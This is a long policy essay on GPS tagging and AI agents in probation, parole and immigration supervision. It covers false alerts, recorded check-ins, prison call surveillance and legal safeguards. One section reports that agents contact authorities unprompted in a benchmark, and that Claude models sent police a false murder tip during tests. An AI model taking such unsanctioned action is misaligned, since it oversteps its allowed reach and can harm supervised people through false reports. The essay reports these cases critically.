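Wisconsin had between 1,250 and 1,500 people on GPS tags when the Center examined its records for May 2017. Their tags generated more than 260,000 alerts that month, or about six per person per day, and staff sorted through 81,000 of them by hand. The monitoring centre lost its mobile connection with 895 people a total of 56,853 times. Lost satellite signals produced another 32,766 alerts, half of them serious enough to investigate.

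The monitoring centre issued 52 arrest warrants in the same month, about one for every 1,560 alerts that staff had sorted, so review stopped almost all alerts from going further. But 13 of the warrants, a quarter, involved people whose equipment had technical problems at around the same time. That is a high share for a step that puts people in jail, although the equipment may not have caused those warrants, since someone with a faulty tag can also break a rule.

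Cody McCormick wore a tag because of a conviction for a sex offence. He was living at his grandmother's house in the country, where poor mobile reception cut his tag off from the monitoring centre. Although police found him where he was supposed to be, they took him to jail. He spent about three days there and lost his job at the family restaurant. Ten months later he spent five days in jail for allegedly spending an hour next to a library, one of his exclusion zones. McCormick said he had only driven past, and his roommate, who was in the car, agreed.

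Aaron Hicks spent three days in jail in October 2011 after his tag lost its signal as he left a barber's shop in Madison. His parole agent later explained that tall buildings and lakes can interfere with reception. The following June, police arrested him because he had been out of range of his tracker for two hours. He said he had left it on the kitchen table while he watched basketball in the next room. He refused to admit to a violation and spent 51 days in jail, according to Wisconsin Watch (2013).

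The corrections department's spokesman told the Center that "there is no such thing as a 'false alert.'" He said that if staff can't resolve an alert, the department takes the person into custody to protect the public and to comply with state laws that require continuous tracking. He has a point about the law, because a tag without a signal isn't tracking anyone, whatever the cause, but that is a much weaker reason to jail a man whom police have just found at home. Brian Schmidt, a sheriff in the rural north of the state, refused to detain someone in a similar case because the warrant seemed to come from a faulty device.

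These cases changed little. In 2013 the department acknowledged that it didn't track how often alerts led to jail and had never audited the system, according to the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism (2013). Legislators asked for a study that year, but it never took place, and the number of people on tags roughly doubled over the next five years. The equipment did get better. People on tags generally told the Center they had fewer malfunctions than before, and a defence lawyer said the same of her clients. Massachusetts went further in 2016 and replaced all 3,000 of its GPS tags because of poor mobile coverage.

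### The hours it takes to check alerts

A conversational agent could create a similar amount of work. In the earlier example, 10,000 check-ins produced 585 alerts, and only 90 of them pointed to a real concern. If staff spend 20 minutes on each alert, listening to the recording, reading the file and calling the person, they need 195 hours, including about 165 hours for false alerts.

About 2,300 people checking in weekly would produce 10,000 check-ins in a month, so the agency would need more than one full-time staff member just for alerts. That isn't unreasonable, because reading all 10,000 check-ins at five minutes each would take 833 hours, and the agency would still save a lot of time. But it will have trouble if it counts the saving without setting aside the 195 hours for alerts.

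Suppose it sets aside only 100 hours. If staff spend 20 minutes on each alert, they check 300 and leave 285 unread, including about 44 real concerns. If they check all 585, they have about ten minutes for each, which may be enough to read a summary and skim the file but not to reach someone who is at work. Staff at Wisconsin's monitoring centre were under similar pressure. The centre had about 96 full-time staff, who could have spent only about 11 minutes on each of the month's 81,000 alerts even if they had done nothing else.

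Colorado officials took five days to respond to an alert that a man on parole had tampered with his tag, and he killed two people, including the head of the state's corrections department, according to the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism. The Associated Press' *Rise in ankle bracelets leaves gaps in monitoring* reported that some agencies had no clear procedure for handling alerts or didn't always follow the one they had.

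Agencies can reduce the load by filtering out brief alerts, but that has risks too. Officials in New York had notifications sent only when an alert lasted more than five minutes. In 2013 a man there evaded monitoring, raped a ten-year-old girl and killed her mother. This case alone can't show whether the filter was a mistake. That also depends on how many pointless arrests the filter prevented, and whether officers who received every brief alert would have noticed his.

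### Passing alerts on unexamined

An office can also clear its backlog by sending alerts on without checking them. In Cook County, more than 80% of the alerts from the sheriff's GPS tags were false, according to a University of Chicago analysis described in Chapman and Frazier's *False alarms*. Call centre staff had to review each alert, and could then note it, ring the person, set off a siren on the tag or send officers to the house. The sheriff's caseload grew from about 2,500 people in 2019 to more than 3,600 in 2021, while the staff shrank from 182 to 134, according to Cook County. The number of people per member of staff therefore rose from about 14 to about 27.

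The people on these tags were awaiting trial, and some repeatedly had to prove that they were at home. Shannon Ross said his tag sent false alerts every day and that officers came to his home more than 20 times in a year and a half. One officer advised him to film himself in his room whenever the tag sent a false alert. On another visit, he said, officers nearly arrested him before his girlfriend brought out the video.

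Prosecutors used the sheriff's reports of violations to decide whether to ask for a higher bond or a return to jail. Tracey Harkins, a defence lawyer, told Chapman and Frazier that the vast majority of judges took these reports at face value, and that she had seen 30 to 40 people sent back to custody because of them since the previous October. In one case the sheriff's office admitted that the technology had failed. According to Harkins, the judge replied that GPS was "the most reliable thing in the world". Prosecutors withdrew their petition against one of her clients after seeing video of him at home, but she said they had already had it for about three months.

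This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But Harkins represents people on tags, and she didn't tally what judges did in every case. We also can't separate trust in the machine from trust in the sheriff's office, because officials sent the judges the reports. An experiment could separate the two by giving judges or officers the same case files, some with planted errors, and telling half of them that software had raised the alert and the other half that a colleague had. If people caught fewer errors when they believed the alert came from software, that would be automation bias.

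Fear of blame may be a bigger problem than trust in machines. An officer who closes an alert will be blamed if the person under supervision goes on to hurt someone, but an officer who passes on a false alert will probably hear no more about it. An officer could therefore have serious doubts about the software and still pass the alert on.

The county's own review found that neither of its two tagging programmes had clear written guidelines on which violations could send someone back to jail. Participants said people were sometimes sent back before a judge had looked at the case. Illinois later began requiring proof of intent for escape charges, and this has been highly effective, according to Chicago Appleseed's *The Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act on Electronic Monitoring*. Prosecutors now file fewer escape charges, and people can dispute a false alert without going straight to jail.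 However, judges often treated the new 60-day reviews as a formality. Chicago Appleseed campaigns for less tagging, but it had no obvious reason to praise one reform and dismiss the other. Limiting the consequences of an alert seems to have worked better than requiring busy judges to review cases again.

### What a conversation adds

When a tag raises an alert, the officers who respond can question the person wearing it. Ross said that one officer tried to pressure him into saying he had gone out to empty the rubbish. The bin was outside, so he would have been admitting to a violation, and he refused. An agent can ask follow-up questions itself, and these could put the same pressure on people without anyone intending it.

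Suppose a tag wrongly reports a man as out at ten at night, and an agent asks him where he was. He says he was at home all evening, having a beer and watching the football with his cousin. That clears up the alert, but he has now admitted to drinking and to seeing a cousin with a criminal record whom he is supposed to avoid. He could have disproved the location with a video, as Ross did, but he will find it much harder to retract these admissions.

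The agent would also write the account that the officer reads. She can check a GPS alert against a map or a bus route, but if the agent reports that the man "became evasive about Friday and played down his drinking", she can check that only against the recording. A fluent paragraph about his motives may also persuade her more than a dot on a map would, although the dot is probably better evidence.

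A record of a conversation can mislead if it leaves out what the chatbot said. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI told the FBI about his messages to ChatGPT, in which he had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only what he had typed, without the chatbot's replies. The agent's questions matter because an answer like "Yes, I suppose so" is weak evidence if the agent had just suggested it.

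An agency could also let its agent contact other people, such as a victim, a hostel manager or the police. This is the most dangerous addition, because the agent could then act on an alert before any officer had reviewed it. Domestic violence advocates in Cook County told the county's reviewers that the false alarms and unnecessary alerts to victims outweighed the benefits of tags. An agent that messaged a woman whenever her former partner missed a check-in could frighten her when his phone battery had just run out. After several such messages, she might ignore a warning of real danger.

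### Models that contact the authorities

Some AI agents contact the authorities without being told to. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes SnitchBench, a test that exposes agents to evidence of serious harm and measures how often they write to government bodies or the media. A missed curfew is much less serious, so the test does not reliably predict how a supervision agent would respond to one. It is still a good reason not to give such an agent an open email account and assume that it will write only to the officer.

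A model can also send police false information. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had sent police a false murder tip during tests (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). A false tip could do more damage to someone on parole than to someone who isn't, because officials may be able to detain a parolee without charging them.

At AI companies, however, staff normally decide whether to report a user. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and they investigate further if it suggests serious harm. The company notifies the police when there is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't specified a target, a method and a time. In a 2025 statement that Al-Sibai quotes, OpenAI said only that it "may" refer cases involving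 an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It also said then that it did not automatically refer suicidal users to the police, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. It says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it hasn't said how many led to arrests or were mistaken, so nobody outside the company can calculate a false-alert rate.

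Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. In September 2026, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company reported her. She now faces a felony charge and told investigators that she uses AI like a diary (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*).

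Human review takes time, even when the threat sounds urgent. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Claude user who wrote on a Friday in August that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and police hadn't arrested him by early September. Brinsa criticizes Anthropic's policies for describing what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly or by what standard, though he doesn't object to the report to police.

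A probation agency that built its agent on a commercial model would have to find out whether these policies applied. If they did, the developer's staff could pass a man's remark to the police before his own officer had seen it, and the staff might not know that he was on probation. The agency's contract might rule this out, but he could not tell that from the conversation.

### Reporting too much or too little

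Failing to report a threat can do far more harm than reporting one mistakenly. In 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company decided the case didn't meet its standard for telling the police, according to OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*. The attacker killed eight people and injured 27, according to Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*. OraCore argues that companies should report sooner and on weaker evidence.

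A lower standard would catch more people like the South Korean man whose threat against Anthropic's headquarters led to an international police operation. Officers visited him and found nothing dangerous, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). An unnecessary visit like that is frightening but soon over for most people, whereas someone on licence in England could be recalled to prison as a result.

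The right standard therefore depends on what the alert will lead to. The agent in the example raised 5.5 false alerts for every true one, so acting on all of them makes sense only if the good done by acting on a true alert is more than 5.5 times the harm done by acting on a false one. A phone call easily meets that condition, but jail usually doesn't. If every alert led to three days in custody, the people behind the 495 false alerts would spend a total of 1,485 days there, and many of the 90 real concerns would be problems such as a lost room, which jail would only make worse.

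If the alert is about a threat to kill a named person, however, police might be right to visit even if nine in ten such alerts were false, provided they went to find out what was happening and hadn't already decided to make an arrest. The man at the bus stop needs only a phone call. If he doesn't answer, his officer has to decide how long to wait before trying something else, and she should wait much less if the agent flagged him as suicidal than if it flagged him as likely to stop reporting.

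## Use of supervision conversations for other purposes

After the officer has called the man at the bus stop and closed the alert, the recording of his check-in remains. It contains his voice, details of his brother's comings and goings, and a hint of past drug use. A year later, a detective looking for the brother might want to hear it, and a company might want it to train its software. Mission creep is the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the original one. Supervision agents are too new to have much history of it, so the best evidence comes from prison phone calls and an immigration app.

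### How new uses build up

Supervision conversations can be put to new uses without anyone having planned it. An agency keeps its recordings because storage is cheap, and staff with a new problem then realise that some of them are relevant. Searching for one more word takes little extra work once the software is running. Eligibility tends to widen too, as it did when England's face check-ins went from a four-region pilot to a national service. People under supervision can do little to prevent this. The American privacy group EPIC (2022) told the Justice Department that users of probation and parole chatbots "lack any capacity to consent". That is too strong for a coaching chatbot that people can ignore, but about right for a required check-in.

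Mission creep can involve a new purpose, new users of the data or a new group of people being monitored. Suppose an agency records check-ins to find out who is about to lose their home. If supervising officers start searching the recordings for undeclared income, that is a new purpose. If the police get access, the data have new users, and if courts make people on bail check in, the agency is monitoring a new group. A safeguard against one of these changes may not prevent the others. Denying the police access, for instance, wouldn't stop supervising officers from looking for undeclared income.

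### What prisons and jails did with phone calls

American prisons and jails recorded nearly all calls long before anyone could listen to more than a few. Verus, made by LEO Technologies, uses Amazon's software to transcribe calls and then searches the transcripts for keywords. LEO began marketing it in 2017, according to The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards*, a 2025 newsletter on AI in prisons. The Marshall Project also reports that at least three states used Verus to look for mentions of coronavirus, and that large prison phone companies have since made AI monitoring a standard part of their service.

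The coronavirus claim comes from The Intercept (2020), which described trials in Georgia prisons, jails in at least seven Alabama counties, and one or more facilities around San Bernardino, California, rather than three statewide programmes. Prisons and jails had first used Verus to prevent suicides and find tips for investigators. In spring 2020, LEO began promoting it as a way to find sick prisoners by flagging words such as "cough".

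Flagging a call could get someone a doctor, but it could also reveal to managers who was complaining. An organiser who worked with prisoners said the prisoners were afraid that saying "coughing" might put a whole dormitory under lockdown, and had discussed using code words. LEO's chief executive said he knew of no retaliation, but that what prisons did with flagged calls was "purely out of our control".

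Public records from Suffolk County, New York, show that the uses of Verus expanded there. The sheriff asked the federal government for $700,000 for the system, calling it a key tool against gangs and violent crime, according to a Thomson Reuters Foundation investigation in The Japan Times (2021). Deputies later circulated lists of prisoners it had flagged for illegally collecting unemployment benefits. Verus also flagged a prisoner who told his father that the jail was covering up a Covid outbreak and talked about contacting the media. Nearly a dozen jail staff and LEO employees received a report on that call.

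Between April 2019 and May 2020, the county monitored more than 2.5 million calls and produced 96 "actionable intelligence reports", or one for about every 26,000 calls. The undersheriff said the technology had prevented suicides and solved violent crimes. Even a few such cases might justify searching many calls, so the low rate of reports doesn't prove the system useless. But there was also a report on a man's plan to call a journalist, which wasn't needed to prevent suicides.

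In Calhoun County, Alabama, jail officials searched for calls in which prisoners said the jail was clean, hoping to use them to defend against lawsuits. This is the clearest example of a new purpose, because the search protected the sheriff without making anyone safer. The chief operating officer of LEO, the supplier, then cited it in a sales pitch to the jail in Cook County, Illinois. Reporters found these cases in emails and contracts, which don't establish how common such searches were, but a supplier can use pitches like this one to spread a new use from one agency to another.

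### Who else gets the recordings

Ohio lawmakers gave outside agencies access to the state's system for analyzing prison calls from the start. The state budget includes $1 million to "transcribe and analyze all inmate phone calls", according to The Marshall Project. Its source, Signal Ohio's *Ohio prisons to use AI to listen in on all inmate calls*, adds that every law enforcement agency in the state will have access, and the amendment published by the Ohio Legislative Service Commission confirms this. The stated aim is safer prisons, but the amendment lets police use the system for criminal investigations of any kind. The amendment describes a pilot, with a report due by 31 December 2026, and a supportive legislator expected it to begin at one prison.

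Police have good reasons to want recordings of jail calls. Rory McBryde, a Michigan prosecutor who founded a rival company, said that men in jail for domestic violence regularly call their partners to threaten them or tell them not to testify. A probation agency could make the same argument for giving detectives access to check-ins. But a prisoner chooses what to say to his girlfriend, whereas a person under supervision is supposed to answer the agent's questions.

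Prison phone systems have also recorded people's calls to their lawyers, which are meant to be private. New York investigators found that Securus, a large prison phone company, had inadvertently recorded about 324 of them among some 700,000 calls, according to Signal Ohio. In four Maine jails the number was nearly 1,000. Such breaches predate the AI tools that The Marshall Project blames for them. Hacked Securus records that The Intercept received in 2015 included at least 14,000 calls to lawyers. AI makes the mistake more serious because a keyword search can bring up a transcript in seconds, while nobody may ever play an old recording.

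### Relatives and former prisoners

The Intercept (2019) reported that officials in New York and in Pinal County, Arizona, had confirmed that their prison phone systems could recognise the voices of the people prisoners called. New York said it would not attach names to those voices, but investigators could still see when the same outsider had spoken to several prisoners.

The software relies on voiceprints, which are mathematical models of how a person sounds. John Dukes had only a few months left at Sing Sing prison in New York when he was told to repeat phrases into a phone or lose his calls. He complied so he could speak to his family. New York and Texas keep the voiceprints after release and can identify former prisoners by name if someone inside calls them. Jails can keep the voiceprints of people whose charges prosecutors later drop, according to The Appeal's *Jails Across the U.S.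 Are Extracting the Voice Prints*.

This could easily affect people on parole. The department that runs New York's prisons also supervises parole, so it already holds voice data from many people who might one day check in by phone. Matching that data to check-in calls could save someone from having to enrol their voice again. It could also reveal that a man on parole had spoken to a prisoner he was supposed to avoid.

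In 2020 LEO Technologies said in a fact sheet that its product Verus was neither voice recognition software nor "a biometrics-based tool". In July 2026 it began selling Verus Voice AI, which lets an agency upload any voice sample and search all its conversations for a match, according to The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call*. LEO says the tool catches prisoners who make calls on each other's accounts, which is a real problem, and that qualified staff review every finding. But its announcement gives no limit on how long it keeps a voice. Someone who accepted keyword searches in 2020 had no reason to expect voice matching.

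*ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has asked suppliers about building voice profiles from calls already in its archives, including profiles of people outside detention who answered the calls. When a supplier asked how long ICE would keep the profiles, the agency replied that it had not yet specified a period. This was a request for information, and ICE may never buy the system.

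LEO Technologies' Verus had transcribed about 84 million minutes of calls by April 2020. The company now puts the total at more than 4.2 billion and has a five-year federal prison contract worth over $106 million, according to Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract*.

### From recordings to training data

Prison phone companies already have the large volume of conversation needed to build a language model for prisons. Securus says it has built one from years of prisoners' texts, phone calls and video calls, according to Scripps News. Its president, Kevin Elder, said the tool can spot "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated". Prisons had recorded the calls to keep order and investigate crimes, but Securus then used them to make a product. Prisoners who objected to this use could have avoided it only by no longer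 calling home.

Elder's claim is also hard to reconcile with how rare serious plots seem to be. If one call in 26,000 contains something worth reporting, as in Suffolk County, a model that wrongly flagged just one in 1,000 harmless calls would produce about 26 false alerts for every real one.

Data from a helping service can end up in a commercial product too. Crisis Text Line, an American suicide helpline, licensed its users' conversations to a company that made software for customer service staff, and stopped after this became public. EPIC warned that such deals could discourage suicidal people from seeking help. It gave no figures, but the worry is reasonable, and it also applies to an AI coach that people under supervision message late at night.

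The check-ins would be even more useful to a company that supplied a supervision agent, because the supervising agency would also know who later went back to prison. But revocations partly reflect officers' decisions. A model trained on North Carolina's records from before its 2011 reform could have learned to predict that Black people would go to prison more often for breaking rules, without separating their behaviour from officers' decisions.

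There is a good argument for some training on supervision conversations. Speech recognition makes more errors with African American English, and developers can't easily fix that without recordings of people who speak it. They could pay volunteers who are not under supervision, but read-aloud sentences or staged interviews may not sound much like a supervision conversation with someone who is tired and waiting at a bus stop. Deleting a recording from either source doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it.

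### SmartLINK and immigration

SmartLINK is a phone app that checks a person's face and location. BI Incorporated, which has long supplied ankle tags to probation and parole agencies, runs the app for an ICE programme that monitors people ICE has not detained. Software much like that used in criminal supervision therefore now monitors many people who have never been convicted of a crime.

The app spread quickly. Nearly 300,000 people were on it in December 2022, according to TRAC's *ICE Increases Use of GPS Monitoring for Immigrants in Alternatives to Detention* (2024). Hankinson (2025) told a congressional committee that it cost about a dollar a day per person, compared with $2.75 for a GPS ankle monitor. The low price made it easier to add people, but the growth doesn't prove net-widening, because ICE might otherwise have detained some of them.

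A cheap app can spread quickly, but a change of policy can reduce its use again. Just under 160,000 people were on the app by March 2024. The whole programme fell from a peak of about 375,000 people in late 2022 (Kocher, *Trump Administration Orders Massive Expansion of GPS Ankle Monitors for Immigrants*) to a little over 182,000 in August 2025 (Morrissey, 2025, *ICE Is Putting Ankle Monitors on People*).

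But monitoring often became stricter for those who stayed in the programme. In June 2025 ICE told staff to use ankle monitors "whenever possible" and to move some people from virtual check-ins to in-person meetings, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE expands use of ankle monitors for immigrants*. The number of people on ankle monitors rose from about 24,000 to roughly 42,000 by early 2026, while total enrolment stayed stable, according to Medill on the Hill. A lawsuit filed that June alleges that the number on ankle monitors had nearly tripled. When the rules changed, people who had agreed to a fairly unintrusive app were already enrolled, and their addresses were known.

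The contractor gains from stricter monitoring. If all 18,000 extra ankle monitors replaced the app, ICE would pay about $11.5 million more a year at Hankinson's prices. *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors* (Terpstra, 2026) reports that the shift is bringing in significant revenue for the largest private operator of ICE detention centres. The company therefore has little financial reason to oppose the policy, though that doesn't mean it caused it.

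### What may happen to an admission

A supervision conversation can also become evidence. The leading US case is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Minnesota v. Murphy*. Marshall Murphy's probation conditions required him to attend a treatment programme for sex offenders and be truthful with his probation officer. He told a counsellor that he had committed a rape and murder in 1974. The counsellor told the officer, who decided that the police should know and then asked Murphy to come in to discuss his treatment. Murphy was angry at what he saw as a breach of confidence and said he felt like calling a lawyer, but he admitted the crimes to her. Prosecutors charged him with murder.

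The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the amendment did not keep Murphy's confession out. He was not in custody, so the probation officer didn't have to warn him of his rights. His probation conditions required him to tell the truth but didn't forbid him to stay silent, and he had never claimed his right to silence. Justice Marshall argued in dissent that someone under such conditions would reasonably think he had to answer.

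The majority did set a limit. If the state threatens, openly or by implication, to revoke someone's probation for claiming the right to silence, his answers count as compelled, and prosecutors can't use them to convict him. But this protection applies only in criminal cases, and a probation revocation isn't one. The man who told an agent he'd had a beer with his cousin hadn't committed a crime by drinking it, yet he could still go to prison for breaking his conditions.

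The Court in *Murphy* was considering a meeting with an officer, so applying the decision to software is an inference. A chatbot user at home is clearly not in custody, which suggests that he would get no warning either. He would have to claim his right to silence, and many chatbots would have no obvious way to record the claim. If he can't finish a check-in without answering every question, and the agency treats an unfinished check-in as a violation, his lawyer could argue that this is the sort of threat the Court had in mind. A "skip" button might defeat that argument, even if the user didn't know that pressing it could protect him.

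### Therapists, coaches and friends

Murphy seems to have expected his counsellor to keep a secret, and people may expect the same of a coach. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court reasoned that therapy depends on trust and held that federal courts can't force a licensed psychotherapist to reveal what a patient said in treatment. A chatbot has no licence, so its users can't count on that rule.

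Therapy required by a sentence is often not fully confidential, because the patient signs a form that lets the therapist report to the probation officer. Federal rules on drug treatment records allow this consent even though, as with electronic tags, the alternative may be prison. A good therapist explains at the first session what the officer will hear, and can report that the patient "attended and took part" without repeating everything they said, whereas chat software may keep every word.

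The Center for Justice Innovation's *The Good-Enough Therapy Bot?* holds that what matters is whether the user can question what a chatbot tells him and "knows who else is listening". A notice on the first screen may not be enough. The designers of the Cincinnati chatbot hoped it would seem like a friend, and people tell friends things without thinking about who else might read them. In Murphy's case, the Court thought that a person on probation should expect an officer to ask about past crimes. He has much less reason to expect such questions from software that has spent three weeks helping him look for a room. If the software shares its records with his officer, he may find out only when the officer brings up something he wrote.

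### When someone is in danger

A coach should still disclose some of what it is told. In 1969 a student at the University of California told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, identifiable to the psychologist as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. *Jaffee* also suggests that confidentiality must give way when only disclosure can prevent serious harm.

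A probation agency has at least as strong a reason to act, since it supervises people partly to protect others. If a man tells the agency's AI coach that he is going to his former wife's house with a knife, a promise of privacy could not justify failing to warn her. Nor could it justify failing to get help for someone who says he has taken an overdose. An agency should offer the coach at night only if someone is available then to receive such messages and act on them.

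Whether to report past crimes is a harder question than whether to report present danger. Murphy's confession concerned a killing seven years earlier, and a rule that covered only present danger would have kept it private. Many people would find that intolerable, above all the victim's family. But if an AI coach reports every past crime, nobody can safely tell it they used heroin last weekend, which an addiction coach needs to know about to be useful. An agency could reasonably report killings and rapes but keep drug use private, provided it told people so before they typed anything.

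Sharing a warning doesn't require sharing the whole conversation. If a woman on licence writes that her former partner is at the door, the police need her address and his name, but they don't need to know that she has been drinking. If her drinking also goes into her file and leads to a recall, she has a good reason not to write the next time he turns up.

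## What oversight an AI supervision agent would need

A person accused of breaking a condition of supervision already has some legal protection, whether an officer or a machine noticed the breach. In the United States, most of it comes from two Supreme Court decisions. One is *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972). Iowa's parole board had sent John Morrissey back to prison after reading his parole officer's written report, and he said he had received no hearing. The Court held that the Constitution requires one.

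### Rights at a US revocation hearing

The Court required two stages. Soon after an arrest, someone other than the officer who reported the violation must decide whether there is probable cause to believe it happened. Before the final decision, the person must get:

- written notice of the alleged violations
- disclosure of the evidence against him
- a chance to speak in person and present witnesses and documents
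- a chance to question the witnesses against him, unless the hearing officer finds good cause to refuse
- a neutral decision-maker, who need not be a judge
- a written statement of the evidence and the reasons for revocation.

A year later, *Gagnon v. Scarpelli* extended these rights to people on probation. The Court also held that the state must sometimes provide a lawyer, especially when the person denies the violation or has a complicated explanation.

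These rights begin late, since an officer can give a warning, ask for more check-ins or phone someone at work without a hearing. When Aaron Hicks's tag first lost its signal in Wisconsin, he spent only three days in jail, and even a prompt hearing might not have got him out sooner. In England and Wales, people on licence who are recalled go back to prison before any review.

### Contesting a machine's summary

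Suppose the man at the bus stop misses his next appointment. His officer asks a court to revoke his probation, partly because the agent's summary of his last check-in says he "intends to stop reporting". He has a right to see the evidence against him, so he should get the summary. It is less clear that he would get the recording if his officer had never listened to it. The Court made its rules with human witnesses and written reports in mind, so lawyers would have to argue over how they apply.

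An AI agent's summary would be hard to test by questioning witnesses at a revocation hearing. The officer could say only what she read on her screen. An engineer from the supplier could describe the software's error rates, but probably couldn't explain why it chose particular words. The court could still accept the summary, because revocation hearings can consider material that a criminal trial would exclude.

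His lawyer would do best to play the recording and ask him what he meant. She could also ask for the agent's questions, the version of the software and any earlier alerts about him that staff had closed. Another easy test would be to have the software summarise the recording again. If the only finding in the new summary was that he was tired, the court would have good reason to doubt the original. If the two summaries matched, that would prove little, because the software could make the same mistake twice.

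The standard of proof should also help him. American courts commonly revoke supervision if they find that a violation more likely than not occurred. In the earlier example, only 15% of the agent's alerts pointed to a real concern, so an alert alone would fall far short of that standard. A lawyer can make this argument only if the agency has measured how often its alerts are right.

### What the rules on AI require

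The Tokyo Rules, the United Nations' minimum standards for sentences served outside prison, don't address digital technology. In *Carefully and humanely progressing responsible and ethical digitisation in probation*, a paper for the probation inspectorate in England and Wales, Knight (2025) sees an urgent need for "concrete directives". Some directives now exist, but none of those described here deals directly with software that questions people and reports their answers.

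The closest existing guidance is the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2024), which covers AI in prisons and probation. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and the UK is a member. The recommendation allows automatic alerts about non-compliance if they improve monitoring and decisions and professionals keep the final responsibility. It also calls for human review and an effective way to complain when a decision based on AI affects someone's human rights. Under the recommendation, AI should assist staff without replacing them or their regular face-to-face contact with the people they supervise. Governments don't have to follow it, and it sets no limits on what an agent may ask or how much evidence staff need before they act on an alert.

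The EU's AI Act is binding, but its most relevant duties don't apply yet. They require risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight for uses the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) lists probation and parole services among the law enforcement authorities whose software can fall into this class. An agent would qualify if it assessed someone's risk of reoffending or judged from their speech whether they were lying. The Cincinnati researchers were working on something close to the second use.

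Under the draft guidelines, software that transcribes an interview and flags a change of tone doesn't count as a lie detector if it draws no conclusion about truthfulness, although it may count as emotion recognition, which is also a high-risk use. An agent would probably count as a lie detector if it reported that a man "became evasive about Friday", but might not if it reported that he "spoke more slowly about Friday". Yet an officer could easily take both reports to mean the same thing.

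Adding a human reviewer wouldn't take an agency's AI system out of the EU AI Act's high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The agency might avoid the law enforcement category by offering an AI coach that only helped people find housing, because the European Commission would apply that category only to software used for law enforcement work. That argument would be much weaker if officers could read what people told the coach.

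EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The duties now apply to this kind of software from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Public authorities could have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, under the transitional rule described in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Act's transparency duties, which include telling people that they are talking to a machine, have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

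In the UK, new rules on automated decisions in law enforcement took full effect on 5 February 2026 as part of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. They apply when a decision seriously harms someone's interests and no human had "meaningful" involvement in it. The agency must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

An agency can skip those steps where it needs to avoid prejudicing "the execution of criminal penalties", which describes much of what probation does. Someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The UK government's guide, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, describes the exemption as limited and gives national security and the obstruction of an inquiry as examples. How widely the service used the criminal penalties ground would matter far more to people on probation.

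The UK rules also don't apply once a human is meaningfully involved. If an officer carefully reads a mistaken summary and recommends recall, these rules give the supervised person no right to contest the decision, though that person may have other ways to challenge it. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, and could require the reviewer to listen to the recording or accept a quick look at the summary as enough.

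In 2025 Virginia, where low-risk people already check in through ShadowTrack, passed a law on AI-based tools that covers probation, parole and correctional supervision. Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), the responsible official must make the decision, and people can challenge an AI recommendation in any way the law already permits. The original bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), went further and would have required officials to record what the AI recommended and why they accepted, changed or rejected it. Another draft the General Assembly considered would have barred decisions made "solely on the basis of" an AI recommendation.

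Neither provision is in the final law, which requires "the involvement of a human decision-maker" without specifying what that person must do. The law also defines AI tools as those that produce recommendations or predictions, so lawyers could disagree about whether it covers conversation summaries. Illinois passed a law on AI in psychotherapy the same year. It might restrict an AI coach that began to provide therapy, but it wasn't written for supervision.

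In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test and monitor high-impact AI and give people a way to appeal. Its memo doesn't bind the state and county agencies that supervise most people on probation and parole, or federal probation officers, who work for the courts.

### What EPIC and the Center for Justice Innovation propose

In its *DOJ Chatbot Market Survey* (2022), EPIC would allow chatbots for basic check-ins if they collect only the data they need, keep it only as long as they need it, use it only for the stated purpose, and undergo regular audits of their effectiveness and privacy. EPIC also opposes letting suppliers use trade secrecy to hide how their products work.

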